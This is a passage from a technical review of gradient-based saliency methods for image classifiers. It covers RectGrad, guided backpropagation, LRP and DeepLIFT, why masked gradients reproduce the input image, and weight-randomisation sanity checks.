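| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Largest activation |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Largest product (RectGrad) |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | Largest absolute product |
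| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | Largest gradient |

The unit with the largest activation adds only 3 to the output, and the unit with the largest gradient adds nothing. The unit with the largest absolute product of activation and gradient has the greatest effect, but it lowers the output by 100. Kim and colleagues reject this last criterion because a classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so they count the units that raise the logit most as the important ones.

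They extend the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. Once the rule has selected a unit in an upper layer, the logit is approximately a linear function of that unit. The unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations below, so the reasoning from the example applies again. They also tried a hybrid that used the ordinary product at the final layer and the absolute product below it, but it often highlighted the background or missed the distinctive parts of the object.

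The earlier objection to the backward mask still applies, because RectGrad with a positive threshold also blocks every negative signal. It therefore loses the same evidence for and against a class as guided backpropagation does.

A high threshold also discards evidence that is spread over many units. Suppose 98 units each add 1 to a score and two units each add 5. A rule that keeps the top 2 per cent of units keeps only the two that add 5, which supply 10 of the total of 108. The map would then omit the many small contributions that make up most of the score.

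### From guided backpropagation to the 98th percentile

With τ = 0, RectGrad's ReLU rule is the same as guided backpropagation's. An activation is never negative after a ReLU, so a · R is positive only if the unit is active and the arriving signal is positive. These two conditions are guided backpropagation's forward and backward masks. The final RectGrad map is therefore the guided map multiplied by the image, with negative values set to zero.

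Adding a small positive number ε to each activation turns the RectGrad rule into the deconvolution rule. The condition becomes 1[(a + ε) · R > 0], and since a + ε is positive even for inactive units, it depends only on the sign of R. This removes the forward mask and keeps the backward one. Kim and colleagues conclude that RectGrad generalises both deconvolution and guided backpropagation, apart from the final multiplication by the image.

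A fixed threshold could block everything in a layer where all the products are small. Kim and colleagues therefore set τ at each layer to the q-th percentile of that layer's products. The user chooses one value of q for the whole network, and the threshold adapts to each layer and image. Kim and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network has 256 units in its last hidden layer, so about five of them would pass a signal at q = 98.

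Kim and colleagues tried different values of q on three photographs of cabbage butterflies. At q = 0 the maps were incomprehensible. They improved sharply up to q = 20, barely changed until q = 80, and then became sparser.

They guess that the plateau occurs because most activations are zero after a ReLU, so most products are zero too. In a layer of 1,000 units with 100 negative products, 750 zeros and 150 positive products, every percentile between the 10th and the 85th is zero, and the rule is the same as guided backpropagation throughout that range. At the 98th percentile, the rule passes gradients only through the 20 units with the largest products.

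The same arithmetic probably explains the poor maps at q = 0, where the threshold is the lowest product in the layer and is usually negative. An inactive unit has a product of zero, which is above a negative threshold, so the rule as written lets its signal through. Negative signals also pass, unless their product is the lowest in the layer. The rule therefore masks almost nothing, and the backward pass is nearly the same as in a network without ReLUs.

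With q below about 80, the method reconstructs the picture as guided backpropagation does. In the butterfly photographs, values between 80 and 90 highlighted the insect together with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, the maps concentrated on the spots on the wing, which Kim and colleagues thought may have influenced the decision most. They used q = 98 in their main visual comparisons because they wanted sparse maps of the important regions, but they didn't derive that value from a calculation. Since the choice of q determines whether the flowers appear in the map, their absence at q = 98 doesn't show that the network ignored them.

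Kim and colleagues say the idea of thresholding by importance applies to any activation function, but it would behave differently in a network with GELU. Few GELU activations are exactly zero, so there would be no wide plateau at τ = 0. GELU can also produce small negative activations. If a unit's activation is −0.1 and the arriving signal is −3, their product is 0.3, so a negative signal could pass a positive threshold.

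### The multiplication by the image

RectGrad's last step multiplies the signal by the pixel values, so a pixel with the value zero is dark in the map regardless of how the network uses it. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, tested how much this matters. They placed a black box on a randomly chosen half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect the box. The network reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on test images, but RectGrad still gave every pixel inside the boxes a score of exactly zero.

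Rescaling the pixel values does not solve the problem. Many ImageNet networks use a scale from −0.5 (black) to 0.5, which puts middle grey at zero. RectGrad then suppresses grey, as Brocki and Chung show with photographs of great grey owls. They also applied RectGrad to a model that generates faces, to find which parts of a picture corresponded to the concept "eyeglasses". It highlighted the area around dark sunglasses but not the lenses.

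The reason for the multiplication is that, for a linear function, the pixel value times its gradient is the amount the score would fall if the pixel became zero. On a scale where black is zero, a black pixel therefore contributes nothing by this measure. But this treats black as the absence of information, even though a network that detects black boxes relies on it. Brocki and Chung propose leaving out the final multiplication and keeping the thresholds inside the network. Their version highlighted the boxes, the sunglasses and the owls better.

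Kim and colleagues describe two optional changes to RectGrad. The first concerns the zeros that a convolutional layer adds around the border of its input to keep the output the same size. These zeros can cause unusually high activations at the border, and RectGrad then sends the signal there because it multiplies by the activation. Their "padding trick" sets the signal at the border to zero before each such convolution in the backward pass. This could make features at the edge of the image faint, but they did not find this to be a significant problem.

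The other change, the proportional redistribution rule, smooths the rough maps that a hard cut-off produces. At a max-pooling layer, it divides the returning signal in proportion to the activations instead of sending all of it to the maximum. For a neighbourhood holding (1, 7, 2, 0), a signal of 0.5 becomes (0.05, 0.35, 0.1, 0). The version with this rule put the least attribution on the corner patch.

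### Whether RectGrad still reproduces the image

A 2018 theorem showed that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly recover the input image, regardless of the network's decision. Kim and colleagues argue that the theorem does not cover RectGrad because its analysis relies on Gaussian distributions, and the product of an activation and a gradient is not Gaussian. Their second reason is that RectGrad's threshold varies from layer to layer.

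The first reason cannot be enough, because the product is just as far from Gaussian at τ = 0, where the ReLU rule is guided backpropagation and the theorem applies. Writing that rule in terms of a product does not change its effect on the signal. The argument therefore depends on the thresholds being well above zero. Even then, it shows only that one proof does not apply, and the maps could still reproduce the image for some other reason.

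*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) places RectGrad in a wider class of rules that filter out negative contributions. It proves that in a random network with one sufficiently large hidden layer, the maps these rules produce approximate the input. The proof requires only that the weights favour no direction, so they don't have to be Gaussian.

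The proof that RectGrad belongs to this class has a gap. The definition requires that filtering increase the sum of activation times signal over a layer. Removing negative products always increases this sum, but a positive threshold also removes small positive products. If a layer's products are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.1, they add up to 1.2, and a threshold of 0.5 reduces the sum to 1.0. The proof therefore holds for RectGrad at τ = 0 but may not hold at a high percentile.

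The experiments by Zheng and colleagues do not depend on this step. In VGG16, a convolutional ImageNet network, they replaced the ordinary ReLU rule with RectGrad's, one layer at a time from the top down. The more layers used the new rule, the more closely the map resembled the input image. This happened with both random and trained weights, though more strongly with random ones. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile, so the result does not directly show what happens at the 98th. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, used the 98th percentile and found that RectGrad's maps, unlike DeepLIFT's, did not depend on the weights of later layers.

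Kim and colleagues ran their own direct test of class sensitivity. They altered ImageNet photographs by an amount too small to notice but designed to change the predicted class. A method that merely redraws the image should give nearly the same map before and after. RectGrad's map often changed a great deal, and it was the only one they judged coherent with the new class labels. In other examples, none of the methods' maps changed much. They concluded that RectGrad was at least as class-sensitive as the alternatives.

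This evidence is weaker than it seems, because altering the image changes the activations as well as the class being explained. With a hard cut-off, slight changes in the products can also change which units survive, so the map may change for reasons unrelated to the class. Explaining a different logit for the same photograph would separate these effects.

### Later rules for removing small or unwanted values

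Some later methods remove small values only at the end. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) starts with a coarse heatmap of the kind Grad-CAM produces and sets the lowest θ per cent of its values to zero, on the assumption that they belong to the background. Kim and colleagues found this kind of final thresholding inadequate for pixel gradients. It may work better here because the backward pass stops at an intermediate layer, before noise can accumulate on the way to the pixels.

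*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) keeps the size of negative gradients and discards only their sign. Like SmoothGrad, it adds random noise to several copies of the image, but it averages the absolute values of the gradients. If a pixel's gradient is +4 in half the copies and −4 in the rest, SmoothGrad gives 0 and this method gives 4. It also measures the variance of each pixel's gradient across the copies. Pixels above a chosen percentile of variance, the 85th in the paper's example, keep their full value, and the method weakens the others by multiplying them by their variance.

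The method treats swings in the gradient as a sign of importance, whereas SmoothGrad was designed to average them away. Huang and Liu report better results than seven other gradient methods on ordinary photographs, skin images and pictures of places. Their quality measure is the network's confidence when given only the map's brightest pixels, multiplied by those pixels' share of the map's total brightness. The second factor rewards a method for suppressing weak values, so a high score is partly a result of the method's design.

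Zhang and McMillan (2025) use layer-by-layer filtering for a different purpose in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They optimise a mask over many steps to find the pixels that are enough to keep a class score high when the rest of the image is replaced. Without restrictions, this search can raise the score without any evidence for the class in the image. On VGG16, it produced the requested class from an entirely black image for 94.7 per cent of the targets.

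Their filter, ClipGrad, compares each unit's current activation with its activation on the original image. It sets a gradient value to zero if following it would move the two activations further apart. For example, if a unit had the value 2 on the original image and now has 3, the filter blocks an increase but allows a decrease. ClipGrad reduced the rate on black images to 0.1 per cent in VGG16. The rate also fell to 0.1 per cent in a vision transformer (from 99.5) and in a convolutional network with GELU (from 100), so the filter does not depend on ReLU.

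The details of such a filter matter, since a variant that blocked changes in only one direction still produced the requested class for 95.2 per cent of black images on VGG16. Zhang and McMillan also measured the average class probability as they restored pixels in the order given by the map. The successful version of the filter lowered this score from 0.729 to 0.512, although simply maximising the score had led the search to exploit the network.

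ClipGrad and RectGrad both block parts of the gradient at each layer. ClipGrad uses the filtered gradient only to guide its search for a mask, and scores each masked image with an ordinary forward pass. RectGrad instead uses the filtered signal as the saliency map, so anything the threshold removes is missing from the explanation.

For vision transformers, *DAVE* (2026) uses averaging instead of a threshold. It isolates one component of the network's gradient and averages it over slightly altered copies of the image, which weakens the parts that vary between copies. A small but consistent contribution can remain after this averaging, whereas RectGrad would remove it at any layer where it fell below the threshold.

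## Why masked gradients redraw the image: the mathematical analyses

Nie, Zhang and Patel applied guided backpropagation to a VGG-16 network with random weights and a photograph of a tabby cat, and the resulting map was a detailed copy of the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, their 2018 paper, calls this image recovery and derives it for a small random network. Sixt and colleagues, who first circulated their analysis in 2019, treated the backward pass as a long product of matrices and showed that under some backpropagation rules the later layers lose nearly all influence on the map. The two proofs cover different rules, and the evidence for guided backpropagation in trained networks is mostly experimental.

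### A patch and eight filters

Nie and colleagues start with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. A filter w on an image patch y produces w · y, the sum of the weights times the pixel values. The resulting unit has a single weight v leading to the chosen logit, so v is also the signal that arrives at the unit in the backward pass. If the signal gets through the ReLU, the convolution adds v times the filter to the map at the position of the patch. The map at each patch is therefore a sum of terms v · w, and the rules differ in which terms they include:

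plain gradient: filters with w · y > 0

deconvolution: filters with v > 0

guided backpropagation: filters with w · y > 0 and v > 0

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the consequence with eight filters in two dimensions. For example, a patch of two pixels might have the values (2, 1), and the filters might be (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The eight filters add up to zero. The forward mask keeps only (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (3, 1). This sum is close to the direction of the patch, although nobody designed the filters to match it.

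Suppose the four surviving filters have weights 2, 1, −1 and −2 for class A, and the opposite weights for class B. The plain gradient is (1, 2) for A and (−1, −2) for B. The guided map is (3, 1) for A, from the first two filters, and (2, −1) for B, from the other two. Both guided maps align positively with the patch, even though the classes have opposite weights. Multiplying each guided map by the patch pixel by pixel and summing gives 7 for A and 3 for B, whereas the plain gradients give 4 and −4.

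In a network without biases, the dot product of the guided backpropagation map with the image is never negative. This is because every filter that passes the forward mask has a positive dot product with the image patch, and every signal that passes the backward mask is positive. The result holds for both random and trained weights, and also for the first layer of a deep network. It guarantees only that the map is somewhat aligned with the image, which is not enough to make the image recognisable.

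### Averaging over random weights

Suppose the network has N filters of p weights each, and the weights in both layers are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation c. The backward mask keeps only the positive top-layer weights. If the blocked weights count as zero, the average top-layer weight after masking is c/√(2π), or about 0.4c.

For the filters, split each one into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along the patch affects w · y, so the forward mask depends on that part alone. The parts at right angles point in all directions equally often and cancel out on average. The parts along the patch do not cancel, because the mask has removed the negative ones. Their average is c/√(2π) as well. The top weights and the filters are independent, so the averages multiply, and the average guided map at the patch is

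N · c/√(2π) · c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖ = (Nc²/2π) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. No class appears in this formula. Any logit gives the same average picture, which is the patch itself.

| Rule | Average top weight passed | Average filter passed | Average map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.4c along the patch | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 0.4c | 0 | 0 |
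| Guided backpropagation | 0.4c | 0.4c along the patch | 0.16Nc² along the patch |

Recovering the image therefore requires both masks. Positive and negative top-layer weights cancel in the plain gradient, while in deconvolution the filters cancel and the formula for the map at a patch does not contain the image.

The result recovers each patch's direction but not its length. A dim patch with the values (1, 3) and a bright one with the values (10, 30) have the same direction, so they appear equally strong in the guided map. Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have the same length in order to conclude that the map approximates the whole image. Without that assumption, the map shows the pattern inside each patch but evens out the differences in strength between patches.

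They thank Leon Sixt in the acknowledgements for pointing out an error in the proof of this theorem. The averages above hold in the published version, but it still contains a slip. They model a blocked filter as a random vector at right angles to the patch, but it actually contributes exactly zero. Both have an average of zero, so the slip doesn't affect image recovery. It does affect their second theorem, about the plain gradient, where it leaves a faint trace of the image in the variance. Setting the blocked filters to zero removes the trace, so the plain gradient of this random network is pure noise. They reached the same conclusion by arguing that the trace was negligible.

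### Why small filters give clear pictures

An average says nothing about how noisy a single map is. In the guided map, one filter's contribution has an average squared length of pc⁴/4, which is c²/2 from the top weight times pc²/2 from the filter. The random parts of different filters are independent, so their squared lengths add. Over N filters the noise has a length of about √N · √p · c²/2, and the picture has a length of Nc²/2π. Dividing the second by the first gives

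signal / noise ≈ √N / (π√p)

Four times as many filters make the picture twice as clear, and four times as many weights per filter make it half as clear.

Nie and colleagues compared two random networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on a cat image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat in the convolutional network and noise in the fully connected one. The convolutional network had 256 filters, each with 147 weights (7 by 7 by 3), which gives a picture-to-noise ratio of 0.42 for a single patch. The filters moved two pixels at a time, so a typical pixel lay in about twelve overlapping patches. The picture adds up across these patches while the noise partly cancels, which raises the ratio to roughly 1.5. The fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units, each with 150,528 weights, which gives a ratio of 0.05.

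They then shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels for the fully connected network and increased its hidden layer to 70,000 units, but the picture was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with only 64 filters. By the formula, the two should be about equally clear, at roughly 0.75 once the overlap is counted. The difference may arise because the convolutional network's picture was larger and a viewer's eye averages over neighbouring pixels. Either way, dozens of small filters were enough for a clear picture, while the fully connected network needed tens of thousands of hidden units to come close. Convolutional networks usually have many small filters, so their guided maps should be crisp even before training.

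### Max-pooling, depth and training

Although deconvolution ignores the image in the random network, it produces recognisable pictures elsewhere, which Nie and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. Suppose four neighbouring units have the outputs (0, 3, 0, 1) after the ReLU. The pooling switch records the position of the 3, so deconvolution sends the signal to an active unit even though it doesn't use the forward mask, which records which units are active.

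Max-pooling switches identify active units imperfectly. If all four outputs in a pooling window are zero, the switch still selects one, and deconvolution sends the signal to an inactive unit. An active unit that is not the maximum receives no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps. When they added a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network, the deconvolution map changed from noise into a recognisable cat, while the guided backpropagation and plain gradient maps changed little. This agrees with Springenberg and colleagues' earlier finding that deconvolution, unlike guided backpropagation, failed without switches.

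For deeper networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first layer behaves like the random top weights, with a mean of zero. In their proof, they ignore the slight effect that any single weight has on whether its unit is active. This step is wrong for guided backpropagation, because that effect, summed over many filters, is what recovers the image. The averaging argument, applied to a higher layer, shows that the guided signal is biased towards the layer's own activations, so its mean is not zero.

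The mistake does not undermine their conclusion. If the signal partly aligns with the activations, the filters that respond most strongly to a patch also receive the largest signals. These filters resemble the patch most, so the picture becomes clearer. Zheng and colleagues later built a theory around this effect, in which the signal aligns with the activations at one layer after another. They call this cascade alignment.

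None of these averages applies directly to trained weights, which are not random. For trained weights, Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument. Trained filters cover only some of the possible patterns. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and stays dark in the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The map becomes a partial copy of the image, and training influences which parts remain.

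Second, they argue that the selection is nearly the same for every class. They picked two units in the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16 and plotted a histogram of each unit's incoming weights. The histograms looked almost identical, so they inferred that all the units in that layer have almost the same guided map. This doesn't follow, because units with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same histogram but respond to opposite patterns.

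The rest of the argument still holds, however, if the units' maps resemble each other for some other reason. Suppose two units have the guided maps (10, 1) and (10, 2). Class A has a weight of +1 on the first unit and −1 on the second, and class B has the reverse. The backward mask removes the negative weights, so the map is (10, 1) for A and (10, 2) for B, which look the same. Keeping the negative weights at this layer would cancel the large shared part and give (0, −1) and (0, 1), leaving only the difference between the classes.

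A partial copy of this kind resembles the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps of the trained VGG-16 with the output of a simple detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. For three photographs the results looked similar, except that the guided maps left out some of the background. This filtering reflects information learned in training, which is consistent with their experiments on a partly trained VGG-16. They repeated the comparison of methods on ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past that layer, and found similar results with an added grid-like texture.

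### Explaining a different class of the same image

Nie and colleagues tested class sensitivity on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they chose two logits at random, computed a saliency map for each logit, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for deconvolution than for guided backpropagation.

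The small distances are good evidence that the masked maps barely respond to the class. The large distance for the plain gradient is less informative, because two images of unrelated noise are also far apart, and the plain gradient changed a great deal even in the random network, which had not learned any class. A map has to change with the class to explain it, but the change may still be meaningless.

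They also altered a photograph of a panda by a tiny amount, chosen to raise the network's error, until the trained VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and deconvolution maps hardly changed despite the new classification. The demonstration is vivid but uses only one image. It also has the same weakness as RectGrad's adversarial test, because the alteration changes the activations as well as the class.

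Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) ran a cleaner test in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. They left each photograph unchanged and compared the maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They described each map by the directions of its local edges and computed the rank correlation between the two descriptions, where 1 means the same outlines. The averages below are for VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs.

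| Rule | Correlation between the two classes' maps |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| RectGrad | 0.99 |
| RectGrad, letting large negative values through | 0.72 |

For RectGrad, this outweighs the adversarial examples with which Kim and colleagues argued that their method is class-sensitive. The outlines stay when only the class changes and the photograph does not. The variant in the last row compares the absolute product of activation and signal with the threshold, so strong evidence against a class also passes. The correlation then falls from 0.99 to 0.72, which suggests that the cause is the removal of negative signals rather than thresholding itself.

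Khakzar and colleagues supported this with a test on photographs that contain several kinds of object. They first counted how often the brightest pixel of the map for a class fell on an object of that class. They then repeated the count, using the map for the network's top class for every object in the photograph. If maps depend on the class, this substitution should lower the score. The score fell from 52.7 to 45.1 per cent for the plain gradient, but only from 48.7 to 47.5 per cent for guided backpropagation and from 51.2 to 50.0 per cent for RectGrad. They noted that even plain gradient maps looked much the same across classes for many images, so removing the backward mask does not guarantee a class-sensitive map.

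Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, object that guided maps still contain information about the class. Using VGG-16, they compared the maps for two labelled objects in the same photograph. Almost exactly the same pixels were zero in both maps, but the maps' average values before rescaling differed by up to 80 per cent. Researchers normally rescale each map before displaying it, which hides this difference.

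A difference in the average is weak evidence, because one map could be a brighter copy of the other. Gu and Tresp's next test is more persuasive. They divided each colour channel of each map by its total, subtracted one class's map from the other's, and kept the positive part. As in the example with (10, 1) and (10, 2), subtraction removes what the maps share. In a photograph of a vulture, the result highlighted the head when the network classified the bird correctly, and the wings when an adversarial alteration caused the network to classify it as a kite. Altering the pixels highlighted by these difference maps also restored more of the network's accuracy on adversarial images than altering the pixels chosen by other methods. Guided maps do vary slightly with the class, but a person looking at one map at a time would not see the difference.

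### A product of non-negative matrices

The second analysis starts from a different family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides the logit among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, and so on down to the pixels. One widely used version, the z⁺ rule, divides each share in proportion to the positive contributions only. If three lower units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and none of its share.

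For a given image, each such step multiplies the signal by a matrix, and the z⁺ rule never produces a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues showed what happens when many such matrices follow one another. Take two units per layer and use the same matrix at each step:

A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

The semicolon separates the rows. The starting signal is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The last column below gives the cosine of the angle between the two signals, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same direction.

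| Layers passed | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |

After three layers, the explanations of two different classes are almost identical. Each step replaces the signals with mixtures of the same two columns, with no negative weights, so the signals can only move closer together. If the 0.4 in the matrix were −0.4, the signals after three layers would be (0.103, 0.345) and (−0.460, −0.012), with a cosine of −0.31. Negative entries allow the classes to stay apart but don't ensure it.

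The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of limited size that converges to a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns, the product of the whole sequence approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every incoming signal into a multiple of the same vector. Later layers can then change only the scale and possibly the sign of the map, and rescaling for display removes the scale. The vector's direction can still depend on the image and on the earlier layers, whose matrices come first in the product.

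Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The non-negative products approached rank one exponentially fast, and after seven steps they had converged to a single direction, within rounding error. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly.

In convolutional layers with 1 by 1 filters, signals at different positions in the image never mix, so convergence happens separately at each position. The later layers can still affect how bright the pattern at a position is, but not the pattern itself. Larger, overlapping filters mix neighbouring positions, so convergence occurs across the whole image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

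### Measuring convergence in trained networks

To see how much this happens in practice, Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at a chosen layer with two different random vectors, propagated both back through the network under the same rule, and computed the cosine similarity between them at every layer. They measured this "cosine similarity convergence" on 200 images, with five random vectors per image, in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

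Under the z⁺ rule, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad at its recommended 98th percentile also reached at least 0.99 in the ImageNet networks. The plain gradient does not converge this way. In convolutional layers, the measure compares the two signals separately at each position, so a cosine of 1 does not rule out differences in brightness between regions of the map.

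Two tests on complete maps cover that gap. In the first, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random logit, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converged scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In the second, they replaced VGG-16's weights with random ones, from the last layer to the first. The maps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising only the last layer did not change the guided backpropagation map. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

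Sixt and colleagues' guided maps differ from those that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the earlier code kept the guided maps from changing when the weights of the early layers were randomized.

The theorem covers fewer methods than the experiments do.

| Method | Basis for the claim about later layers |
| --- | --- |
| z⁺ rule, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation | Theorem and experiments |
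| LRP with some negative shares | Experiments; converges at common settings |
| PatternAttribution | Partial analysis of its matrices, and experiments |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad | Experiments |
| DeepLIFT | Experiments show no convergence |

The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because its layer matrices contain the network's ordinary weights, many of which are negative, and because it applies a ReLU to the signal itself. Which entries survive the ReLU depends on the signal, so no single matrix describes the step. The same is true of deconvolution, and RectGrad replaces the ReLU with a threshold that also depends on the signal. Sixt and colleagues say that these methods fail differently from the z⁺ rule, and cite Nie and colleagues' analysis of guided backpropagation.

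The averaging argument suggests why two random signals should end up alike under guided backpropagation. The image fixes each layer's activations, so if each masked layer pulls the signal towards that layer's activations, two signals that start far apart move towards the same target. The derivation holds only for random weights, and no proof yet explains the high cosines measured in the trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

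### How DeepLIFT keeps the classes apart

DeepLIFT, the method that uses a reference image, also modifies the backward pass, yet its maps changed with the logit and with the later weights. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but it doesn't converge because each kind can turn into the other. For example, a negative contribution becomes positive when it passes back through a negative weight. Guided backpropagation prevents this conversion, as in the saturation example.

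Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between positive and negative contributions from DeepLIFT. In their altered version, positive contributions pass only through positive weights and negative contributions only through negative weights, so the two never mix and each behaves like a product of non-negative matrices. The altered method converged, as the theorem predicts. Both this experiment and the RectGrad variant of Khakzar and colleagues changed little else, so together they are direct evidence that discarding or isolating negative values causes the loss of class sensitivity.

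Keeping some negative values does not always prevent convergence. One version of LRP, which doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, still converged. Giving negative shares more weight, with a factor of 5 for positive shares and 4 for negative ones, reduced convergence in VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. In ResNet-50, even this version converged considerably. The noise users wanted to remove and the class information they wanted to keep seem to depend on the same negative signals.

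Other researchers have tried to restore class sensitivity by using a signed rule only in the fully connected layers at the top and a mostly positive one in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the weights of VGG-16 did change these maps, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. The fine structure inside each region stayed the same, because the signal still converged as it passed through the convolutional layers. In Guided Grad-CAM, too, the class affects the brightness of regions but not the fine structure inside them. Using the signed rule only at the top helped less in ResNet-50, because that network has only one fully connected layer and its last convolutional layers already mix most of the image.

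Sixt and colleagues suggest that such failures went unnoticed partly because most ImageNet photographs contain a single object. A map that outlines the only dog in the picture looks like a good explanation of "dog", regardless of how the map was produced. They also acknowledge that the loss may do little harm in some tasks. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, small local features can be enough to predict the diagnosis, and a scan rarely contains evidence for a competing class.

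## Experiments that replace trained weights with random ones

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by computing a trained network's map, randomizing some or all of the weights, and measuring how similar the new map was to the original. They reported that guided backpropagation produced almost the same map each time. Later experiments support this finding for layers near the output but contradict it for early layers, where randomizing the weights visibly changes the map.

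### How the weight-randomisation test works

A network with random weights keeps its architecture (the number of layers, the filter sizes and the pooling) but classifies no better than chance. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network one layer at a time, from the layer that computes the logits down towards the pixels, leaving each layer random as they moved to the next. In a separate series, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which showed how much the saliency map depended on that layer.

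In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 for ImageNet and smaller networks for two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They trained one convolutional network and one fully connected network on each of the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, these reached 99.2 and 98.7 per cent accuracy, respectively. Inception v3 is built from blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, so they randomised it block by block, in 17 steps. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

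To compare two maps, they rescaled both to the range from −1 to 1 and used several measures. Spearman's rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. They computed it on both signed and absolute pixel values. The choice matters a great deal because a map and its exact negative score −1 on signed values and +1 on absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, here 5 pixels wide. They also correlated the directions of local edges. As a check, they compared the plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

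### What happened to the maps

| Method | As layers became random, from the top down |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient times input | The outline stayed visible, but the signs no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any stage |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change at any stage |

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and found the same division between methods. The guided maps stayed almost the same whichever layer they randomised. They also tested a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The trained network's guided map was almost impossible to tell apart from that of a completely random network.

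Randomizing the weights changed the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in a way that someone looking at them would have missed. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

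Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps from changing when the weights of the early layers were randomized. The cascade randomizes those layers last, so the bug affects its final steps, including the comparison with a fully random network, and may also have affected the X-ray example. "No change at any stage" is therefore too strong for guided backpropagation. The result for the upper layers stands, because Sixt and colleagues found the same thing with their own code.

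### Training on shuffled labels

Unlike a random network, a network trained on shuffled labels has learned a great deal, but nothing about how images relate to their classes. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. It could do this only by memorising individual images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

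The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. The guided maps also changed visibly, so this experiment doesn't show that they are independent of the labels, but they still looked reasonable. For a handwritten zero, the guided map of the network trained on shuffled labels was positive over most of the digit, and a reader could easily have taken it for an explanation of why the picture was a zero.

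I would not put much weight on the digits, however. An MNIST image contains only a white stroke on a black background, so even a network that memorises individual images has to use the stroke to tell them apart. A map that highlights the stroke may therefore be correct for both networks. The experiment shows that a plausible guided map is no evidence that a network has learned the right thing, but it is less informative about whether the map is wrong.

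### How an untrained filter draws edges

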